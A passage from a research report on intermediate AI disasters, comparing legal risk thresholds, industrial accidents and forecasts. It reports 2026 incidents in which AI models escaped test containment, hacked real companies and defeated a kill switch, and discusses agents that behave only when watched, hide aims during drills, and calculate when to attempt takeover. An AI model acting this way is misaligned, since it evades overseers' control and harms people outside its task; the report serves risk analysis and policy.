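| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | Yes, if a frontier model evaded control |
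| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss-of-control scenario | None | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market | Probably, if it happened in the EU |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, given as examples | Yes |
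| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes, because of the deaths |
| OECD | AI disaster | Disruption that may test or exceed a community's capacity to cope | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI catastrophe | Dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Sotala | Catastrophic risk | Ten million deaths | No |
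| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected | No |

Thresholds for "catastrophic" therefore range from about 50 people to about 800 million, a factor of some 16 million. Part of the gap arises because California counts people who die or suffer serious injury, while Grey and Segerie count everyone affected. One of their historical examples is the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under 10% of those then alive. Sotala's threshold is a fairer comparison because it counts deaths, and it is still 200,000 times California's.

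Of these definitions, only Grey and Segerie's has an upper limit, which excludes events that permanently prevent recovery. Human extinction would meet California's definition if it came from a single incident of a listed kind. The legal category includes both a chemical leak that injures 51 people and extinction, so when a company says it has reduced "catastrophic risk," readers can't tell which of them has become less likely.

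### What a low threshold makes possible

A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion has practical advantages, mainly because events of that size have happened before. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage. An evaluator can test whether a model could carry out a similar attack alone and estimate the cost from the historical record. There is no such record for permanent disempowerment. An insurer can also price and pay for a $1 billion loss, which would be impossible for extinction.

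Courts can apply SB 53's standard because they can count casualties and value damaged property. Brookings argues that the standard turns an abstract debate about AI safety into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate. Brookings is right about the duty to manage and disclose risks, which California's attorney general can enforce by seeking up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer violates it by, for example, failing to publish a framework, follow it or report an incident, but not simply by releasing a dangerous model.

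We may also learn little about existential risk from a developer's compliance. A developer could concentrate on stopping criminals from using its model to hack banks or make a pathogen, since those are familiar ways to cause $1 billion of damage or 50 deaths. Many safeguards against such misuse depend on the model following its developer's intentions and refusing the criminal's request. A misaligned model that was trying to take power would not be following those intentions. Success at preventing misuse is therefore weak evidence that a developer can prevent a takeover, even though the law puts both in the same category.

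Defenders of the low threshold can reply that smaller and larger disasters share many early signs. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers track whether a model can evade monitoring of its reasoning and, at the highest tier, acquire resources despite active countermeasures. A misaligned AI might use these abilities to seize a power grid or to take permanent control of the world, so tests for the smaller disaster also help assess the risk of the larger one. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

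This reply is convincing for tests of what models can do, but less so for incidents that have already happened. For example, OpenAI reported in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026 its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is just the kind of precursor that the reply relies on. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

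The law's wording makes this result plausible. If an incident causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, it is reportable only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and thereby shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

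Even so, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, saying that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. But a lawsuit four months later is a poor substitute for a report within 15 days, especially if other developers' models could escape in the same way.

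OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to require a report whenever a frontier model escapes its developer's control, even if no one is hurt, and to keep the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion for deciding which risks a developer must manage.

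## How far an AI disaster would resemble an industrial disaster

People who forecast an intermediate AI disaster often name it after an industrial one. According to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant an attack on energy systems that causes "a massive brownout" and disables power grids or the world's financial system for a long time. He thought humanity could recover from it.

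According to Landymore, AI systems could carry out the attack on their own or under people's direction. Only the first would be a loss of control, so the forecast could come true without one. Hinton thinks AI could do even worse, and later that month he saw "a significant chance" that it would exterminate humanity, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

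In the organisational risks chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used Chernobyl and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, both in 1986, to argue that organisations full of experts can cause disasters without malice. They thought AI might be even harder to run safely, because engineers have a well-tested theory of how reactors and rockets work but no comparable theory for AI.

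### Deaths and costs at Bhopal, Chernobyl and CrowdStrike

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. The central government later cited 5,295 when it sought more compensation, and Amnesty International's figure of more than 22,000 includes people who died of the effects in later years. According to a 2006 government affidavit, the leak caused 558,125 injuries, about 3,900 of them severe and permanent. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement.

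At Chernobyl, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, according to the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The number of later deaths from cancer is much more disputed. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die from their exposure. In 2006 the World Health Organization added about 5,000 deaths in less contaminated areas, and Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 deaths.

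Nobody can settle this dispute by counting deaths, because many of the predicted deaths come from multiplying a tiny extra risk by a huge population. If 500 million people each faced an extra one-in-50,000 chance of fatal cancer, 10,000 would die. But roughly 100 million of them would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 10,000. The totals therefore depend on whether very small doses carry a proportionally small risk, and on how much of Europe the estimate covers.

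The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best comparison for a purely digital failure. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a firm that analyses risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

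| Event | Deaths | Cost | Time to stop the source | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | 3,787 (state government) to more than 22,000 (Amnesty International) | $470 million settlement | A few hours | Toxic waste stayed at the site for 40 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 within months; estimates of later deaths run from 4,000 to 93,000 | $235 billion over 30 years, by Belarus's estimate of its own losses | About ten days | An exclusion zone still surrounds the plant |
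| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None confirmed | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | 78 minutes | About ten days for almost all computers |

For disasters that kill many people, the number of deaths is a better measure of severity than financial cost, even when the number is uncertain. Ranked by cost, the CrowdStrike software outage was worse than Bhopal, which hardly anyone would accept. Adjusted for inflation, the Bhopal settlement is worth only about $1.2 billion, too little to count as Bounded in Stix and colleagues' taxonomy, while the CrowdStrike outage easily qualifies. The settlement was the amount one company agreed to pay, and it came to less than $850 for each recorded injury.

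A blackout caused by AI that killed 40 people and cost $20 billion would exceed Chernobyl's early death toll but cost less than a tenth of what Belarus says it lost from the accident. Hinton's forecast gives no figure for deaths or costs, so people could disagree about whether such a blackout had fulfilled it. The regional blackout in this report's running example would kill 5,000 people, close to the official toll at Bhopal.

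### Causes that AI and industry share

An AI disaster would most resemble an industrial disaster in its causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are *tightly coupled*, meaning a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene.

Power grids are tightly coupled, so a failure in one part can spread quickly to others. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working and the operators didn't notice. Over the next two hours, several power lines sagged into trees and failed. The final collapse took less than ten minutes and cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. AI agents running that grid would have faced the same coupling, and they might have acted on the same wrong information about the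 grid within seconds.

Organisations can also leave known dangers in place for years. At Bhopal, managers had shut off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and a tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. In 1982, Union Carbide's own inspectors had warned of a possible toxic release. At Chernobyl, operators had disabled several protections to run a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly raised the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, as an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency later recorded. They hadn't fixed it, and Chernobyl's operators didn't know about it.

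Barrett and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to AI. Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any component has broken. It describes a system as a loop. A *controller*, such as a human operator, sends commands to a *controlled process*, such as a grid run by AI agents, and sensors send data back. The controller also relies on a *process model*, which for a human is a set of beliefs about how the process works.

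Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. Next they draw the control loop and ask how each command could become unsafe. The controller might fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analysts look for what could cause any of these errors.

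In the regional blackout, the crucial command is to disconnect the agents. The operators might never give it, because a corrupted sensor shows a healthy grid. They might give it too late, because the agents open breakers faster than anyone can read an alarm. Or they might hesitate, because the utility no longer employs enough people to run the grid by hand. Barrett and colleagues expect timing mistakes to be especially hard to prevent when an AI works much faster than its human controllers. They also point out that a disaster can happen even when every part of the control loop works as intended.

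Their worked example is hypothetical. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chat conversations and flag possible bomb threats, and the researchers look for ways in which it could miss one. They find causes all around the loop:

- The staff depend on the agent so heavily that they stop correcting its mistakes.
- The agency takes so long to approve an update that the plotters have already changed their code words.
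- The agent predicts which of its decisions the staff will check, and follows instructions only in those cases.
- The agent discovers better signs of a plot than the agency's list of keywords. The staff notice that it is ignoring the keywords and order it back to the list, which makes an attack more likely.

In the last case, the humans regain control and the danger increases. The staff assume that an agent which departs from the list must be getting worse. Their process model is false, but nobody has made a careless mistake.

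Barrett and colleagues found the method straightforward to apply, and many of the causes on their general list fitted the example. This is modest evidence, because they wrote both the list and the example and tested neither against a real accident. They also considered only one simple loop, which leaves out AI systems that collude with each other or modify themselves. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people.

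One useful lesson from industry is how controls weaken over time. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed the approach behind STPA, found that organisations often grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong. Managers relax rules that seem unnecessary, and operators' beliefs about the system go out of date. Eventually a small event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators may then concentrate on that event, when they should ask why the organisation let its controls decay. Regular audits can find the decay before an accident happens. A year without accidents is weaker evidence that the controls work, because it may only have been luck.

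### Copies, speed and resistance

An AI disaster could be harder to contain than an industrial one because an AI system can run in thousands of places at once, and shutting down one copy does not stop the others. A chemical plant has one site and a limited stock of poison. The leak at Bhopal ended once most of the contents of one tank had escaped. Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe, but it came from one known reactor, where engineers could concentrate their work.

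Ordinary software already has some of this character. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update to its security program with an error that the company's tests had missed. Because the program runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. This was a simple fault that the company understood quickly and that did not resist correction.

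In one of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of, a security AI locks administrators out of American infrastructure. This would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, but with an active AI in place of a faulty file. The lockout could happen about as fast as the CrowdStrike crash, because security software needs deep access to every machine it protects. The harm would grow for as long as the lockout lasted, as hospitals turned patients away and cargo piled up at the ports.

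Recovery would be the slowest stage. Withdrawing an update would no longer be enough, because the AI would still have the access it had gained. Engineers would have to rebuild machines from clean copies while it tried to get back in, and they couldn't safely reconnect a hospital's repaired systems until they trusted the networks around them. Stix and colleagues' figure of $13.3 trillion is about 2,500 times the estimated loss from the CrowdStrike outage. That ratio is very rough because it rests on their comparison with hurricanes, but the AI's resistance to removal is a good reason to expect much larger losses.

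Drills are also less informative if an AI may resist control. A reactor follows the same physics in a drill as in an emergency, so a well-designed drill is good evidence of how it will behave in a real one. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that hides its aims during testing and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Such a system might shut down promptly in every drill but refuse in an emergency.

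As a partial reply, Barrett and colleagues point out that Leveson's approach already covers systems that include people, who can also deceive and resist. A chief executive controls an organisation whose thousands of members collectively know far more than any one person, so a less capable controller can sometimes govern a more capable process. The same methods might not work on AI, because employees are slower than software, can't copy themselves and usually have their own reasons to report a conspiracy. Barrett and colleagues accept that the speed and scale of AI deception could be different in kind.

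A small error can also change what an AI system does without making it less capable, whereas a cracked valve usually makes a plant work worse. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a training run at OpenAI in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people had rated lowest. It still wrote fluent English, but all of it was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

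All this makes it harder to demonstrate safety in advance. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI adopted them as a long-term goal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in those industries would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

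People can erase faulty software, restore a backup and send a correction to every connected copy, whereas an accident at a chemical plant or reactor can leave toxic chemicals or radioactive caesium in the soil. An AI failure that affected only data might therefore be much easier to recover from than Chernobyl. Recovery is harder once the failure has killed people or destroyed equipment, such as a grid's transformers. It also depends on who controls the backups and the update channels. If the defenders keep control of them, they can repair thousands of machines almost as fast as the fault spread.

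### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models got past their intended limits in 2026, which gives some evidence about which of these features real failures have. The best-documented group is four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

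Much of this would be familiar to an accident investigator. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a safeguard that everyone relied on was missing. Detection was also slow. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which dated from January and wasn't discovered until August. It found no others as severe in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the alignment of its models.

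Misalignment has no equivalent in industrial failures such as a badly fitted pipe. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems under attack were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, Claude kept to the exercises it had been given and never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. In some cases it tried to stop the task. These four incidents therefore involved the organisational failures of an industrial accident and some misalignment, but not the spreading copies or the resistance that would make an AI disaster so different.

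A second set of tests had internet access by design. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the task was to hack and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

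Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the four break-ins.

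OpenAI's September incident is the most relevant to whether people can stop an AI system. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

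An emergency stop also failed at Chernobyl, with far worse consequences. The new system can stop jobs in much less than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike needed to withdraw its update, but only on computers that OpenAI controls. If a model had copied itself to someone else's computers, stopping the original job would not stop the copy.

None of these incidents approaches the scale of the industrial cases. Fifteen systems ran the malware, compared with 8.5 million that crashed in 2024, and there are no known deaths. Stix and colleagues would probably classify all the incidents as Deviations. They are better evidence that controls can fail than of how much harm a failure would do. The Bhopal plant also had smaller accidents before the 1984 disaster, including one that killed a worker in 1981, and nobody could have predicted the 1984 death toll from them.

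A far deadlier event in 2026 had a disputed connection to AI. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) recounts press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

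The toll of the strike in Minab was more than twice California's threshold of 50 casualties, and outdated information and ignored warnings are common causes of industrial disasters. But nobody has established that there was a loss of control. The strike was a human decision based on bad information if officers understood what they were approving and could have cancelled it, but it was closer to passive loss of control if they were approving targets too quickly to check them.

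## How likely an intermediate disaster is compared with an existential one

The AI failures of 2026 did little direct harm. Some writers expect most AI disasters to be either similarly minor or close to extinction in severity, because an AI system will be either too weak to do great damage or strong enough to take over completely. Others expect a wide range of disasters in between. The available forecasts mostly support the second view, but hardly any cover disasters as small as Bhopal.

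### Why a capable AI might wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue for a gap between that outcome and the far smaller harm much weaker systems would do. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second, so if it acted against humanity at all, it would win. An AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence", they write, doesn't destroy "a tenth of the planet", just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

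Moderately capable AI systems might do little harm because they would wait until they were stronger before trying to seize power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI needs some understanding of its situation to see that power would be useful, and that with much the same understanding it would see that people would catch it if it tried to seize power too early. If AI systems reach both insights at about the same time, the period in which they openly try to take power and fail could be very short, or might never happen.

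This is a good reason to expect few failed takeovers by highly capable AI, but it applies only to deliberate attempts by systems that estimate their chances of success accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for intermediate disasters. They think a clear AI disaster would almost have to come from a system much less capable than a superintelligence, and they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". That would be misuse rather than loss of control, but it would be an enormous disaster that humanity could survive.

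Reaching the moon is also a misleading comparison because it is all-or-nothing, while damage comes in every size. People with stone tools were far from space travel, yet many large animal species died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which tries to estimate AI risk from historical comparisons, uses these extinctions as one guide to what a more intelligent newcomer might do.

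Waiting can also be a bad strategy for an AI. Sotala argued that a rival might move first and that the AI's developers might replace it. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over today and would have a 90% chance in a year, but there is an 85% chance that its developers will retrain or retire it before then. If it waits, its chance of success is 0.15 × 0.90, or 13.5%. It does better by acting now, even though four out of five such attempts would fail. The result changes if the AI expects its successor to share its aims, because being replaced would then do little to hinder them. Some failed attempts would end before they did much harm, but others might cause a nationwide blackout first.

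### Uneven abilities and unplanned failures

AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. One that could break into any power company might still misjudge how quickly engineers would isolate the grid, or fail to account for its own data centre's need for electricity. Carlsmith points out that an AI could outperform the best individual workers and still lose to a large organisation with AI tools of its own. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that deployed systems will fail in increasingly severe ways, such as by stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, and that humans will manage to contain them.

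The gap argument is weaker in a world with many different AI systems than in a world with one. If ten misaligned AIs each had a 5% chance of acting too early and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten copies of the same model would probably make the same decision, so their combined chance would be closer to 5%.

People might also contain a system only partly. If an AI had copied itself so widely that removing it meant shutting down the internet, they might let it keep limited power. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last, because an AI with long-term aims would have strong reason to keep expanding. People might not know for decades whether the disaster would become existential.

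The gap argument does not apply to pure malfunctions, because a malfunctioning AI does not choose when to act. If a corrupted sensor causes AI agents running a power grid to open the wrong breakers, the harm depends on what people have connected the agents to, so the same fault could black out one town or half a continent.

Even a deliberate attack has to get through several stages before it becomes existential. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery then fails too. A disaster that gets through the early stages but not the last would be intermediate. This sequence gives reason to expect intermediate disasters only if there is a fair chance of preventing the later stages once the earlier ones have happened. There often would be after an accident. A very capable AI, however, would plan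 to get through all the stages together, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some of them could happen at the same time.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

Killing all eight billion people is much harder than killing a great many of them. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, setting aside whether it would want to. The three researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, as one of them, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

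Vermeer and his colleagues thought nuclear weapons would most likely fail to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The AI would then have to infect or otherwise kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

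Ordinary global warming would not be enough to wipe out humanity, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, but they were unclear about how AI would help cause it.

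Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

An AI with only the first three could kill billions of people and then stop working when the power stations failed. Vermeer also writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. If that is right, a malfunction could cause a terrible disaster but would almost certainly leave survivors. This is the best evidence in the study that disasters can fall between minor harm and extinction.

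The RAND team warned, though, that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Even if the survivors never died out, they might never rebuild.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction by any method and at any pace. The organisation also objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods that RAND researchers had thought of.

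The Dutch example shows that a conqueror can take control with few deaths, but also that this control can be temporary. The Netherlands regained its independence in 1945 because other countries were still fighting. An AI that controlled one country would face similar opposition, and if it were defeated, the episode would be an intermediate disaster. If an AI completely controlled the world, nobody would be left outside its control to defeat it. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to expect many disasters short of extinction, but much weaker reason to expect many short of permanent disempowerment.

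Freitas-Groff's comparisons suggest a similar difference. They give a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 chance that AI causes extinction by 2070, depending on how one combines them. They also suggest that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans control now. Freitas-Groff expects the overall existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two ranges. These are rough starting points that depend heavily on which comparisons one trusts. A transfer of resources also might not involve a disaster.

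### Probabilities for power-seeking failures

Carlsmith's report, first made public in April 2021, includes a calculation that gives a probability for an intermediate disaster. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith divided the route to existential catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In May 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Each running product below is a premise's probability multiplied by the probabilities of all the premises before it.

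| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
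| Deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith estimated a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI would do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070 and a 5.4% chance that it would disempower humanity. The difference, about 8%, is the chance that it would do that much damage without disempowering humanity. Carlsmith thought that a failure this damaging was somewhat more likely than not to stop short of disempowerment.

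The superforecasters' figures leave about a 10% chance of an intermediate disaster, close to Carlsmith's 8%, even though they put the chance of disempowerment at only a tenth of Carlsmith's. The disagreement about existential risk was therefore mostly about whether a costly failure would grow, rather than whether one would happen. The superforecasters' column is approximate, because multiplying a group's typical answers doesn't always give the group's overall view. Here, multiplying gives a 0.2% chance that all six premises are true, but the superforecasters' own estimate was 1%.

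Carlsmith's numbers are also uncertain. Low and high values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and Carlsmith wrote that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the probability of existential catastrophe to more than 10% but gave no new figures for each premise, so the 8% probability of an intermediate disaster cannot be updated. If alignment looked harder and the third premise rose from 40% to 80%, the total would double and the probability of an intermediate disaster would also double, to about 16%. If costly failures looked more likely to grow and the fifth premise rose from 40% to 80%, the total would still double, but the probability of an intermediate disaster would fall to less than 3%.

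AI agents have improved greatly since 2021, and companies compete to build them, so the first two premises now look much more certain. Treating both as true and keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises the chance of failures costing more than $1 trillion to 26%, and the chance of such failures that stop short of disempowerment to about 16%. The relative likelihood of intermediate and existential disasters does not change, because the first two premises affect both equally.

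The 8% does not measure the chance of an intermediate disaster as this report defines one. The $1 trillion is the combined cost of all such failures, so a thousand thefts of $1 billion each would reach it without any single great disaster. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, so one AI accident of that size would not reach it. The calculation also omits pure malfunctions. And Carlsmith's method would count a future with a large but contained disaster followed by a takeover only under disempowerment. For the last three reasons, the chance of at least one intermediate disaster could be far higher than 8%.

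In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the structure of Carlsmith's calculation. Carlsmith had asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland thought the real task was to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, and that Carlsmith's framing led people to underestimate the risk. The objection also matters for estimates of intermediate disasters. If AI systems did $2 trillion of damage in 2065 and people contained them but kept using similar ones, the calculation would count this as a failure short of existential catastrophe, even though one might still follow.

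### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the risks concerned, debated 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only specialists, and later stages brought the two together.

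Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. It is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, because even the Black Death, which killed about 20% of the world's population, took decades. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

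| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75 points |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 9 points |

Both groups thought an AI disaster that killed at least 800 million people would probably not kill everyone. The superforecasters' medians imply that some people would survive in about four out of five such disasters, and the specialists' imply about three out of four, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough answer.

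The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Extinction would therefore follow about one nuclear catastrophe in 50, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, since even sceptical forecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction.

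Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried about the subject. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. The superforecasters had shown their skill on questions that resolved within about two years, which is a poor test of judgment about 2100. They also underestimated AI spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI probably spent more than that on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

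How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Experts with settled views would probably vary less between the two formats, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

The tournament also defined its outcomes by the number of deaths, regardless of whether humanity could recover. An irreversible collapse that left half of humanity alive would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, and permanent disempowerment without deaths would count as neither. The figures separate extinction from lesser death tolls, which is close to, but not the same as, the distinction between existential and intermediate disasters.

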